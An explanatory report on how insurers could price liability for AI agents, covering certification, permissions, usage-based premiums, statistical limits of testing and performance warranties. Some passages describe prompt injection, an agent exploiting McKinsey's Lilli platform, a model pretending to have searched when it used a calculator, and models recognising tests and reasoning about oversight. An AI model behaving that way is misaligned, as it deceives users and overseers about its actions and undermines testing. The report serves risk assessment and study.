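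The record of Underwriters Laboratories gives some reason for optimism about certification. In 1996 it introduced a standard for devices that cut the power when they detect dangerous electrical arcs, and the US electrical code began to require the devices in 1999. Trout and colleagues report that home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, a 27% drop. Other changes to homes and appliances may explain part of the decline. Certification may also be less informative for AI agents, because a company can change an agent the day after it passes a test, while an electrical device stays much the same.

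An insurer would need many customers to measure the effect of an AI certificate. If 5% of uncertified companies made a claim each year and certification halved that rate, the insurer would have to follow about 900 certified and 900 uncertified companies for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even then, the comparison could mislead, because careful companies might be more likely to get certified, or dubious ones might be, as with TRUSTe's seal.

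Comparing certified companies with one another would partly avoid this problem. AIUC tests their agents every quarter, so its insurers could check whether agents with worse scores later cause more claims per interaction. They could start by comparing near misses instead of claims.

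## Which features of an AI deployment determine its exposure?

A certificate covers an agent, but two companies can use the same agent for very different work. Trout and colleagues compare a certified agent that makes trades on its own at a brokerage with one that summarizes documents inside a law firm. The model and guardrails might be identical, but a bad trade can lose money within seconds, while a lawyer who notices a bad summary can throw it away.

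The amounts at stake also differ. In their simulations, Xu and colleagues assume that an agent can affect an average of $2,000 of assets at a customer that uses it only to look things up, $35,000 at a software company and $250,000 in a financial operations team. If the agent fails equally often and destroys the same share of the assets in each case, the financial team's expected loss is 125 times the first customer's. An underwriter can replace these assumed amounts with the applicant's own figures.

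### What the agent can do

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, separates an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the actions that the agent's tools and permissions allow, and autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself how to reach a goal. For an insurer, the action-space mostly limits the severity of losses, since an agent that can only read a database can't delete it, however freely it plans its work.

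An AI system's autonomy affects how many of its mistakes go uncaught. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement: a person approves every action, approves significant steps, approves only critical steps, or just observes. Suppose a retailer's agent handles 2,000 refund requests a day, and a person approves those above $200. If 1,900 requests fall below that limit and average $50, the agent pays out up to $95,000 a day without review.

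An agent that only gives advice can still cause losses. A tribunal held Air Canada to what its chatbot had told a customer about refunds, so the chatbot didn't need the power to issue refunds to cause a loss. Advice is safer when the person receiving it can recognize a mistake, as a lawyer might when reading a summary of a familiar case. Customers asking about a refund policy usually can't recognize a wrong answer.

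Customer-facing systems create more potential plaintiffs, but internal ones can also be dangerous. Trout and colleagues describe an autonomous agent that exploited a flaw in Lilli, an internal AI platform with more than 40,000 users at the consulting firm McKinsey. Within two hours, the agent could read and change the platform's database, including the AI's instructions.

Reversibility matters because a company can repair some mistakes cheaply. Xu and colleagues give each type of action a score from 0 (harmless to undo) to 1 (permanent).

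| Action | Irreversibility score |
|---|---|
| Reading or searching | 0.00 |
| Editing a file whose old versions are saved | 0.10 |
| Deleting something that staff can restore | 0.70 |
| Sending an email to an outsider | 0.80 |
| Completing a financial transaction | 0.90 |
| Deleting something permanently | 1.00 |

The scores are the researchers' judgments, and the right score depends on the company. A deletion is reversible only if the backup works, so an underwriter should ask when staff last restored data from it.

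Access to data and money is easier to limit than the model's behavior. If the payment system caps an agent's refunds at $10,000 a day, the agent can't lose more than that on refunds, whatever the model does. An underwriter should ask about these limits separately from logins, because a valid credential does not establish which actions an agent is authorized to take (OpenAI, *Agent security in the enterprise*, 2026).

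A narrow task is easier to test and to compare with other companies' experience. Broad agents can fail in ways that nobody thought to test. The extreme case is an agent that controls a computer and browser. IMDA notes that such an agent can do anything a person could do with them, so an underwriter would learn very little from a short list of its tools.

The applicant's sector affects how much an error costs. Trout and colleagues consider an agent in financial services riskier than the same agent managing a shop's inventory, because its errors can lead to regulatory action, market losses and claims that the company breached its duties to clients. But a bank's agent also tends to handle more money, so an insurer that charges extra for both the sector and the amount of money handled may count part of the risk twice.

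Agents that work together can pass errors to one another. If ten agents each complete one step correctly 99% of the time, and none catches another's mistakes, about one job in ten will contain an error. A second agent's opinion does not always help. In one experiment that Trout and colleagues cite, two agents each correctly recognized a scam but then agreed with each other instead of verifying it, which left them overconfident about the system's safety. However, dividing the work lets a company give each agent fewer permissions. An underwriter therefore needs to know how many agents there are and how they check one another.

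### Checking permissions with the rule of two

An underwriter can use the "rule of two" to check both an applicant's agents and its managers' knowledge. The rule builds on a warning in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) that an attacker can steal private data by hiding instructions in a web page or email that an agent reads. This is called prompt injection, and no one has found a reliable way to prevent it.

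Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the warning beyond theft. Under this rule, an agent may have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrusted inputs, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. If it needs all three, a person must approve its actions, or the company must have another reliable way to check them.

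Meta gives the example of an email agent. A company could protect it by letting it read only emails from trusted senders, keeping it away from private messages, or having a person check each email before it goes out.

| Agent | What the company restricts | How |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Actions and communication | The user confirms bookings and payments, and the agent visits only web addresses from trusted sources |
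| Web research assistant | Private data | The browser runs in isolation, without data from the user's earlier sessions |
| Internal coding agent | Untrusted inputs | A filter checks who wrote each piece of data |

To apply the rule, an underwriter can ask for each agent's data sources, tools and permissions, and note which of the three properties it has. Access settings are better evidence than a manager's description. For an agent with all three, the underwriter should check the approval records, because Meta warns that a user may confirm a request blindly. Permissions can change in minutes, so the policy should require the company to report any change that gives an agent a third property.

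Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because the rule is a defense against prompt injection. Meta says it does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. A coding agent like Replit's could comply with the rule and still delete a database, since it would need only access to the database and the ability to change it.

Some attacks also need only two of the properties. Willison, commenting as simonw (2025) in *New prompt injection papers*, objected that an agent able to read untrusted content and make changes may do harm without access to private data. For example, a malicious comment could cause an agent to delete a company's public web pages. Meta's wording covers some of these cases because the website might count as a sensitive system. Trout and colleagues' version mentions only private data, so an underwriter should use Meta's.

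### Revenue, headcount or use?

Insurers often measure a company's exposure by its revenue or size. These figures are easy to get and hard to fake, and revenue was the strongest predictor of cyber claims in Gallagher Re's study. But revenue and size can be poor measures of how much work a company gives to AI.

Suppose two companies each have $50 million in revenue and 200 employees. One uses an agent to summarize 1,000 internal documents a month, and the other uses a phone agent to handle 100,000 customer calls a month. If one task in 10,000 leads to a $5,000 claim at both companies, the first should expect to lose $6,000 a year and the second $600,000. An insurer that priced on revenue or headcount would charge them the same premium.

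Use can also change quickly within a company. Trout and colleagues report that, in the experience of AIUC's partners, use typically jumps once a company moves from a pilot to full production. A price fixed during the pilot would not account for this increase, so an insurer could instead charge a deposit and adjust the premium at the end of the year.

Completed tasks, such as calls answered or refunds issued, are a better measure of use than tokens or spending because they are closer to what causes claims. Providers count tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If a retailer switches to a model that reasons at length before answering, the number of tokens could rise tenfold while the number of refunds stays the same. Spending can fall when prices do, even if use does not. For refunds, the total value would be a better measure still.

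An insurer could use the volume of tasks to estimate how often claims will occur, but revenue probably remains useful for helping to estimate how large they will be. Trout and colleagues expect some wrongful-death suits over AI to settle for millions of dollars, partly because the defendants are wealthy.

### Are incidents per use really falling?

An insurer that charges by use needs to know the rate of incidents per use. AIUC estimates that this rate fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, based on two indices it built from public data.

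The incident index averages four series: reports in the public AI Incident Database, OpenAI's disclosures about harmful content, Anthropic's disclosures about banned accounts and child-safety reports, and lawsuits over generative AI. The usage index averages Gemini's monthly users, ChatGPT's weekly users, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens processed and business spending on models. AIUC counts business spending twice because the other four series mostly reflect consumers. With 2023 set to 1, the 2025 incident index was 3.77 and the usage index was 19.26, so the ratio of incidents to usage was about 0.20.

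AIUC tested this result by leaving out one series at a time. The 2025 ratio was then between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level. When AIUC left out two series at a time, the ratio fell in 35 of 36 cases. In the exception, the incident index included only the two companies' disclosures and rose to 145.8. AIUC blames this partly on missing data for 2023. But if two of the four series averaged 145.8, the average of all four would be at least 73, not 3.77, so AIUC must have handled the missing data in a way it doesn't describe.

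The data have deeper problems, most of which Trout and colleagues acknowledge. Three annual figures are too few to establish a trend. Incident reports depend on media attention, and companies that look harder for misuse find more of it. The companies' figures also include harms they prevented, and the lawsuits include unproven harms. Businesses have reason to hide their failures, which biases the count no matter how AIUC combines the series.

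The usage index also has biases. For example, Google's token count includes the AI it runs on every search. If much of the growth comes from simple, low-risk uses like this, incidents per use will fall even if no system becomes safer.

How far rates have fallen depends heavily on the comparison. Public incidents per dollar of business spending fell by 91% over two years. But in the only comparison within one company, OpenAI's moderation actions grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions per message fell by only about 12%. Better detection may have hidden part of the improvement. An underwriter can reasonably expect old rates to be too high, but should not price in an 80% discount.

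Even if the estimate is right, the incident index almost quadrupled in two years because use grew so fast. Premiums tied to revenue could fall behind claims even as the technology became safer.

### What a provider's records could show

Applicants whose premiums depend on usage have a reason to underreport it, so insurers would want an independent count. Model and cloud providers already collect much of this data. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers partner with these providers, much as cyber insurers have partnered with cloud companies.

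| Record | What an underwriter could learn |
|---|---|
| Requests and tokens | How much the company uses AI, and whether use is growing |
| Model version | Whether the company has changed models since its last test |
| Filter settings and blocked requests | Whether the provider's filter is on and how often it acts |
| Tool calls | How often the agent makes payments, runs code or changes outside systems |
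| Approval events | Whether a person reviews the steps that the company said they would |
| Categories of output | Whether a support agent has started giving financial advice |
| Changes of access keys | Whether the company follows basic security practice |

Some of these records are ambiguous. Many blocked requests could mean that a system is under attack, that its users are careless or that the filter is too strict. Providers also see only part of what happens. A model provider may see an agent request a refund but not whether the retailer's own system decides to pay it. If the retailer uses three providers, each sees only its own share of the activity.

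Sharing the full records would create serious privacy problems because an agent's logs may contain medical questions, bank details or trade secrets. A hospital can agree to share its own data with an insurer, but its patients may not have agreed to let the insurer read their conversations.

Trout and colleagues suggest anonymized, aggregate data on model outputs. This helps protect the patients, but the hospital can't be anonymous to the insurer setting its premium. The hospital may worry that the insurer will use the data to refuse a claim, or that a plaintiff will obtain the data in court. Trout and colleagues note that companies already suppress the findings of investigations because they fear creating evidence of negligence.

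An insurer could reduce these concerns by collecting counts instead of text. The contract could list each item the provider will share, how long the insurer may keep it and how the insurer may use it. The company could keep the full logs and release the relevant ones only after a claim. A small company's consent would still be doubtful if it could not afford cover without agreeing to share data.

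### Pricing one task at a time

Xu and colleagues propose pricing insurance for each task separately, using the agent's trace, which is the record of its actions and messages. The insured unit is an "episode", which combines one customer, one task and one trace with the assets at risk and the terms of the policy. They limit the method to agents with a defined role, meaning a fixed type of task, limited permissions and comparable past records.

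The method gives every action five features:

- Irreversibility (α) is how hard the action is to undo.
- Blast radius (β) is how many files, records or systems it could affect.
- Uncertainty (γ) is how unsure the agent is, which a tester can estimate by checking whether repeated attempts agree.
- Timing (δ) is when the action happens during the task.
- Attribution (ε) is how clearly the logs would show that the agent caused a loss.

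For coding tasks, the action's risk score is

r = α × [0.35 σ(β) + 0.25 γ + 0.15 δ + 0.25 ε]

where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Because α multiplies everything else, an action that only reads data scores zero.

The score for the whole task, R, is 60% of the average action score plus 40% of the average among the riskiest actions. The estimated chance of failure is p = σ(6R − 3). The expected claim is then

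p × v × (1 − ρ) × average insured loss

Here v is a discount for losses that would be hard to attribute to the agent, and ρ is the share that the customer bears. The insured loss is what remains after subtracting the deductible, up to the policy's limit.

In one example, an agent repairs some code and then changes a live customer database without a trial run. Eight of its ten actions change nothing and score zero. The code edit scores 0.081 and the database change 0.621, so the average across all ten is 0.070. This gives R = 0.6 × 0.070 + 0.4 × 0.621 = 0.290 and a 22% chance of failure. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is about $6,450 before any deductible or discount. The suggested premium, which includes a charge for bad outcomes, is $12,324.

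That result depends on treating one action as the riskiest group. Elsewhere, the study uses the riskiest fifth, which would be two of the ten actions. The chance of failure would then be 13% and the expected loss about $3,800. Either way, prevention looks cheaper than insurance. An engineer's review, which the study assumes costs $80, would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of failure by 0.3 percentage points.

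Xu and colleagues tested whether the risk scores could identify failures in 5,000 real runs by coding agents. They used the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Their method had an AUC of 0.637, compared with 0.676 for a neural network trained on the sequence of tools and 0.658 for a simpler model that ignored the order of the tools.

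The researchers accept the lower accuracy because an insurer can explain their score to a customer. But they report an AUC of only 0.548 for R alone. Converting R into a probability with their formula can't change which runs rank highest, so it can't explain the rise to 0.637, and the study leaves the source of that improvement unclear. A failed coding task also doesn't necessarily lead to an insurance claim.

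The pricing results look much stronger. In a synthetic portfolio of 25,000 episodes, a single price for every customer missed the expected loss by an average of $17,700, compared with $569 for prices based on the traces.

However, the simulation makes this task easy. For each episode, the program set a true probability of failure, then created most of the action features by adding small random errors to that probability and rescaling it. It multiplied the same probability by an average cost to get the "true" expected loss. The estimated and true probabilities had a rank correlation of 0.948, where 1 would be a perfect match, because the program had built most of the features from the true probability.

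Much of the improvement may also come from knowing the type of task. In the study's scenarios, the average expected loss is $75,200 for a financial task and $300 for a document task. An insurer could learn the type of task by asking what the agent does, without seeing any traces.

The $569 figure therefore shows that the method is consistent with its own assumptions, not that it predicts real claims. Xu and colleagues also applied the method to 1,000 real coding traces, but their rules still assigned the customers and dollar losses. An expert accepted 295 of 300 labels produced by those rules, which suggests that the labels are reasonable. The researchers say this does not confirm the size of the losses, and they do not offer their prices as final insurance rates.

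The formula's link between risky actions and failure might reverse for some types of agent. In a small test on customer-service tasks, some agents failed because company rules stopped them from acting. Their traces contained few risky actions, so a formula fitted to coding agents would have rated them as safe.

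## How can test performance be turned into an expected failure rate?

An underwriter who knows that an agent will handle a million tasks a year still needs to know what share will go wrong. Because the insurer is covering one particular system, it needs a performance evaluation, which measures how often that system fails at its own job with the instructions, data, tools and filters it will have in use. Developers publish many test scores, but most come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that anyone can run on any model to compare how well models do at, say, law exams or code repair.

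A model can score highly on one task and do badly on a similar one. Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* notes that GPT-4, a 2023 model, beat almost all human test takers on the verbal parts of two admissions exams. It did considerably worse on the quantitative parts and could not solve complex problems in programming contests. Those results are long out of date, but it still makes sense to conclude, as Munich Re does, that nobody can set one reliable performance threshold for a general-purpose model.

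Benchmarks are still useful as a warning. If a retailer moves its agent to a model with much lower scores, the underwriter has a good reason to ask for a new evaluation.

### From a test to a claim

The tester first needs a realistic sample of tasks, ideally drawn at random from records of real use. Suppose 70% of the questions to a retailer's chatbot are about deliveries, 25% about returns and 5% about disputed refunds, and it fails on 0.1%, 0.5% and 4% of them. Its overall failure rate is about 0.4%. A test with equal numbers of each kind would give 1.5%, almost four times too high. The tester can still include extra refund disputes, which account for about half of the failures, as long as the final calculation weights them at 5%.

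The tester also has to define failure before the test starts, including whether an accurate answer fails if it is rude or leaves out a deadline. The definition should match what the policy covers, since rudeness rarely leads to a claim for financial loss. Munich Re wants the insurer and the company to define false information and harmful content clearly, and to evaluate the model on a single specified task.

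After measuring the failure rate, the underwriter has to estimate how many failures cost anyone money. A customer may ignore a wrong answer, or an employee may correct it. Some losses never become claims, because the victim doesn't notice the loss or accepts an apology. The expected loss is the product of five numbers.

| Number | Example | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in a year | 1,000,000 | Usage records |
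| Failure rate | 0.05% | Performance evaluation |
| Share of failures that cause a loss | 10% | Review of past failures |
| Share of losses that become claims | 10% | Complaints and legal records |
| Average claim | $20,000 | Claims for similar human errors |

In this example, 500 failures lead to 50 losses and five claims, for an expected loss of $100,000. The evaluation supplies only one of the five numbers used to calculate this. If 30% of failures caused a loss instead of 10%, the expected loss would triple, and further testing would not reveal the difference.

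These later steps have the least evidence. Joerg Proeve, a consultant to insurers, writes in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* that underwriters need a signal that correlates with loss frequency and that they can link to loss size. He has seen no public demonstration of this whole chain.

### What a clean test proves

A good system may pass every test and still fail sometimes. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n. After n clean runs, the failure rate is therefore below 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the "rule of three".

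After 3,000 test runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. At one million uses a year, the system could fail up to 1,000 times. If 1% of failures become claims of $20,000 each, the expected annual loss could be between near zero and $200,000. Lowering the top of that range to $20,000 would take about 30,000 test runs without a failure.

OpenAI researchers used the same arithmetic when they checked about 100,000 conversations for bad behavior. A behavior with a true rate of roughly 0.003% had a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

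The upper bound is a cautious limit, so an insurer that charged it to everyone would overcharge most customers. A common central estimate adds half a failure to the count, which gives an expected loss of about $33,000 after 3,000 runs without a failure. Another convention adds a whole failure and gives about $67,000. The test results give no reason to prefer either convention, so the choice between them can double the price.

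A single failure in 3,000 runs would raise the upper bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%, or from $200,000 to about $316,000. This change is fairly small, so an underwriter should not treat a perfect record as fundamentally different from a nearly perfect one.

A person would need 2,500 hours to check 30,000 test answers at five minutes each. Testers therefore often use another AI model as the grader, but graders make mistakes. If the grader misses half of all failures, the true upper bound on the failure rate is twice the one calculated from its grades. False alarms do less harm, because a person can check the few answers that the grader marks as failures.

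Related test cases weaken the bound much more. Suppose the 3,000 runs consist of 300 scenarios, each reworded ten times. If the system always handles all ten versions of a scenario the same way, the test contains only 300 independent runs. The upper bound then rises to 1%, and the maximum expected loss rises to $2 million.

Usually the versions will be only partly related. Statisticians approximate the effective number of runs as

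n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the number of versions of each scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 runs are worth about 545, and the maximum expected loss is $1.1 million. A tester can't estimate this correlation from a clean test, because there are no failures to show whether they occur together. A cautious underwriter would count scenarios instead of runs.

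Dividing a test among many risks has a similar effect. If the testers divided the 5,835 tests of ElevenLabs' voice agents evenly among the 14 risk categories, each category had about 417. Even if the agents had passed every test, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.7% for any one category, compared with 0.05% overall. The tests also used attacks and other difficult scenarios, so their failure rate would not be the rate in ordinary use.

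### Policies that pay when a model underperforms

Some insurers already write policies around measured error rates. *Insuring AI* (Prosiegel, 2023), a presentation by a Munich Re underwriter, compares a model's predictions to a portfolio of insurance policies. Both have an expected rate of bad outcomes, and Munich Re's aiSure insures against model errors above the expected rate. If a company expects its fraud detector to miss 2% of frauds and the detector misses 2%, the company bears those losses itself.

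Munich Re first reviews how the company prepares its data and how it trains, monitors and updates the model. It then examines stress tests and checks whether accuracy varied over time or between subsets of the data. According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the premium depends on the model's quality and how stable its performance is. For example, a model whose monthly accuracy ranges from 88% to 99% would sometimes miss a monthly target of 92%, while one that stays between 94% and 96% would not, even if both average 95%.

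The insurer and the client agree on the target in advance. According to *AI & machine learning insurance*, by the insurance broker Superscript, the client answers a set of questions in this process, and the client's technical team then has about three calls with the insurer. Mosaic, an insurer that sells aiSure cover of up to €15 million, sets each threshold according to the model and the guarantee its provider has given customers. Dennis Bertram, Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, gives two examples in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*, a property valuation within 10% of the sale price and a tool that catches at least 98% of fraudulent transactions.

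A small change in the guaranteed detection rate can greatly change the risk. Suppose a tool catches 98% of frauds on average, and a customer has 500 frauds a year. If the contract guarantees 98%, the tool falls short when it misses more than ten frauds, which will happen by chance in about 42% of years. If the contract guarantees 97%, the tool would have to miss more than 15, which would happen in only about 5% of years. An insurer therefore needs to know how many cases the customer will use to measure performance, as well as the percentage in the contract.

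Mosaic requires past data that compare the model's predictions with real outcomes, and it monitors the threshold with the same kind of data. Such data are easier to get for property valuations, where a sale reveals the price, than for fraud, where some cases are never discovered. Bertram says the product has claims experience behind it, but Munich Re does not publish its losses.

For generative AI, Munich Re proposes paying when damage has occurred and the model has also performed worse than the agreed threshold. The tests should cover every kind of input the application accepts, or at least a representative sample. If the application depends on another company's model and that model gets worse, Munich Re may pause the cover, change the threshold or charge more. This limits the insurer's exposure to a bad update but could leave the customer with less cover when it needs more.

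Munich Re also describes a policy without a percentage threshold. In its example, a bank replaces its property valuers with AI, and the insurer pays when the AI makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made. A single bad valuation can lead to a payment, but someone has to decide what a competent valuer would have done.

Armilla's early product was a warranty on AI software bought from a vendor. One80 Intermediaries' *AI Software Performance Warranty* (2024), a sample term sheet, takes the accuracy and fairness targets from Armilla's assessment of the model. The customer must notify the vendor of a problem and allow time for a fix before asking Armilla for reimbursement.

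The premium is 3% to 5% of the software's subscription price, and Armilla will pay at most the annual cost of the model. For software that costs $200,000 a year, the customer would pay $6,000 to $10,000 for up to $200,000 of cover. If the software's mistakes cost the customer $2 million, Armilla would pay at most a tenth of that. The assessment costs another $10,000 to $20,000, more than the premium, although several customers of the same vendor can share one assessment.

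The warranty does not cover models that receive inaccurate or incomplete data compared with the data Armilla examined, models that the vendor has modified in a way that changes their performance, or failures caused by an attack. These exclusions keep the warranty close to the test conditions, which makes the test a better guide to Armilla's losses, but they leave the customer without cover for many of the failures that a test is least likely to predict.

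Armilla's newer liability policy seems broader. Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* offers up to $5 million per model. In one illustrative scenario, a purchasing agent falls below the policy's order-accuracy target and orders from the wrong suppliers, and the policy covers the resulting claims from clients. In another, a loan model makes mistakes after its input data change, and the policy covers a partner bank's claim. Armilla warns that actual cover depends on the policy's wording.

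Insurance that pays when average performance falls may not cover a rare, expensive mistake. Ground News' *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors*, a summary of press reports, gives a fall in accuracy from 95% to 85% as an example of what would trigger Armilla's cover. If a chatbot answers 100,000 questions, one invented refund policy lowers its accuracy by 0.001 percentage points. According to PYMNTS's *Insurers Begin Covering AI Mishap-Related Losses*, whether Armilla's policy would have covered Air Canada's loss depended on how the airline's chatbot was found to have performed. An underwriter should therefore check whether a policy pays for individual errors or only for a decline in average performance.

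Outcomes can also take a long time to become known. MKIII, whose model predicts loan defaults for credit unions, has performance cover from both insurers. Munich Re's *Case Study* describes insurance for MKIII's losses from inaccurate predictions, while Armilla (2025) promises compensation for verified losses if accuracy falls below thresholds it has verified. Neither announcement gives a threshold. A borrower may default two years after the model approves the loan, so a one-year policy could end before anyone can tell how accurate the model was.

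### Can a small test predict rare failures?

The rule of three counts every clean run equally, even though some may have come close to failing. Language model outputs are partly random, so a model could answer a dangerous question harmfully once in 1,000 tries. A test that included the question once would probably record no failure.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured this hidden risk. For each question, they estimated the probability p that the model would give a harmful answer. They then converted p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Among the riskiest questions, there is approximately a straight-line relationship between the score and the logarithm of how rare such questions are:

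log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here one question in n has a score of at least ψ. The researchers used the ten highest scores in a small test to estimate a and b, then extended the line to rarer questions. A test of 1,000 questions could produce a forecast for the riskiest question in 100,000.

They tested this on questions about how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 questions for each. When they used 900 questions to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes and models they tried, the figure was 72%. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the questions.

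The share of questions that regularly produce a failure matters more to an insurer than the single worst question. Forecasts of that share were typically wrong by a factor of about six or seven, compared with more than 2,000 for the simpler method. If an insurer's true expected loss were $100,000, an error of a factor of six would produce an estimate of either about $17,000 or $600,000. That is too imprecise for setting an exact premium, but it could still help an underwriter decide which risks to decline.

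The method also requires more access than an underwriter usually has. Most of the experiments used the model's internal probabilities for particular words. Without those, a tester has to ask each question many times. Jones and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, collecting at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 questions. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest question would produce a harmful answer more than half the time.

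Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, drew the test questions and the simulated real-world questions from the same source. Their results therefore show that a small sample can help forecast a larger one of the same kind, but not whether a tester's questions resemble those that customers will ask.

### Do tests predict what happens in real use?

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares OpenAI's predictions with what happened after it released its models. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying information, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An AI grader counted several kinds of bad behavior. After the release, the researchers used the same grader on real conversations with the new model. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between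 August 2025 and March 2026.

The predictions were fairly good. Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. The method correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of the 13 behaviors whose rates changed by at least half. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that previously caused bad behavior, were right about the direction for only seven.

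However, for GPT-5.4, the replayed conversations scored no better on average than a forecast that assumed no change from the previous model, and gave a better estimate for only 11 of 20 behaviors. They were more useful when rates changed by at least half, giving a better estimate in eight of 11 cases. An underwriter renewing a policy could therefore start with last year's observed failure rate and use new tests mainly to look for large changes.

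The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Over a million uses, that would mean 352 failures instead of the predicted 17. With the earlier assumptions about claims, the expected loss would be about $70,000 instead of $3,400.

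This error seems to come mostly from differences between the test software and the software in real use. After separating the causes, the researchers estimated that their worst error would have been only about a factor of 2.5 if the two setups had matched. An underwriter should therefore ask whether the applicant tested the agent with the same tools, settings and software that its customers will use.

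Most insured companies differ from the users in this study, which left out conversations from ChatGPT Enterprise and from businesses that build on OpenAI's models. But a company could use the same method on its own records, for example by replaying last month's customer questions through an updated agent. A tester without such records could use public conversations, but when OpenAI did this with WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

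Replaying an agent's work is harder because its actions can have real effects. A test that repeated last month's refund requests might pay the refunds again. To avoid this, OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses when it replayed about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions. A GPT-5.4 judge then compared real sessions with imitations and had to pick the real one in each pair. A fully convincing imitation would fool the judge 50% of the time. The judge was fooled 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% once the imitating model had access to the original session, the code and other records.

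Failure rates also change while the same model is in use. For the typical behavior, Williams and colleagues found more variation within one release than between that release and the next, although OpenAI's changes to the model's instructions may explain some of it. A test run in one week could therefore give a poor estimate for the whole year.

An insurer can't use an ordinary test to estimate how often very rare disasters will happen. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Writing about OpenAI's monitoring of real conversations, Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, similarly warns that some unknown failures appear only across the full range of real-world use. An insurer can still limit its losses from such failures by capping what it will pay.

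### Selective scores and models that recognize tests

Applicants can also make their systems look safer by choosing which results to report. An agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a failure. If the applicant repeats that test 20 times, it has about a 64% chance of getting at least one failure-free result, which it could send to the insurer without changing any numbers. Testing 20 slightly different versions of the agent and reporting the best result would have the same effect.

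An underwriter can reduce this problem by choosing the tasks, keeping them secret until the test and asking for the results of every attempt. The model provider's bills could help confirm the number of attempts, because 19 extra tests would add 57,000 runs. The applicant should also specify in advance which version it will test and what counts as a failure. Williams and colleagues similarly registered their hypotheses and scoring rules in advance, then reported that one hypothesis had failed.

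Even an honestly run test can give misleading results if the model behaves differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 try to distinguish tests from real conversations. They also checked the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test or was considering how people oversee it.

| Type of conversation | Detector calls it a test | Model's reasoning mentions a safety test | Model reasons about oversight |
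|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed real conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly working against people's wishes) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on a task | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The detector mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. It was also asked directly whether the conversation was a test, so its high success rate shows that a model can recognize tests, not that it always thinks about them. The figures for written reasoning are more worrying for an insurer, because graders judged more often in the safety tests than in the replayed conversations that thoughts about being tested had affected the model's decisions.

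If a model fails less often when its input looks like a test, repeating the same test will only make the insurer more confident in a failure rate that is too low. Replaying real conversations is a better remedy because it removes most signs of a test. An underwriter can also compare the agent's failure rate in tests with its rate in a random sample of actual work. A large gap would be a reason to distrust the test, whether the model was reacting to signs of a test or the tasks were unrealistic.

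### Are current evaluations good enough for underwriting?

Gallagher Re's June 2026 report *Anthropic's Fourth Way* argues that current evaluation methods "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose" (quoted in Insurance Thought Leadership). According to Global Reinsurance, the broker objects that benchmarks score a model's ability on fixed tasks and don't fully capture its behavior outside controlled conditions. *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods* (Mixides, 2026) also reports the broker's complaint that evaluations emphasize measured performance over behavior in real operations.

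This is a strong objection to pricing from benchmark scores, but a weaker one to using a test that runs the insured company's own system on a realistic sample of its work. OpenAI's results support this distinction, since replayed conversations predicted changes in real use much better than a collection of difficult prompts did. Even with a realistic test, the underwriter still has to estimate how many failures will become claims.

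The report also warns about models that outsiders can't test. Its main example is Mythos, which Anthropic first released only to a vetted group of partners. "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced," Gallagher Re's Ed Pocock said, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*. That goes too far for many applicants, because an insurer could still test a company's finished product through that company's own access to the model, even if it couldn't examine the model separately.

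Restricted access is a bigger problem for accumulation risk. A test of one retailer's agent can't show whether an update to the underlying model would make 500 retailers' agents fail on the same day. Gallagher Re says current benchmarks were not designed to capture such correlated failures either.

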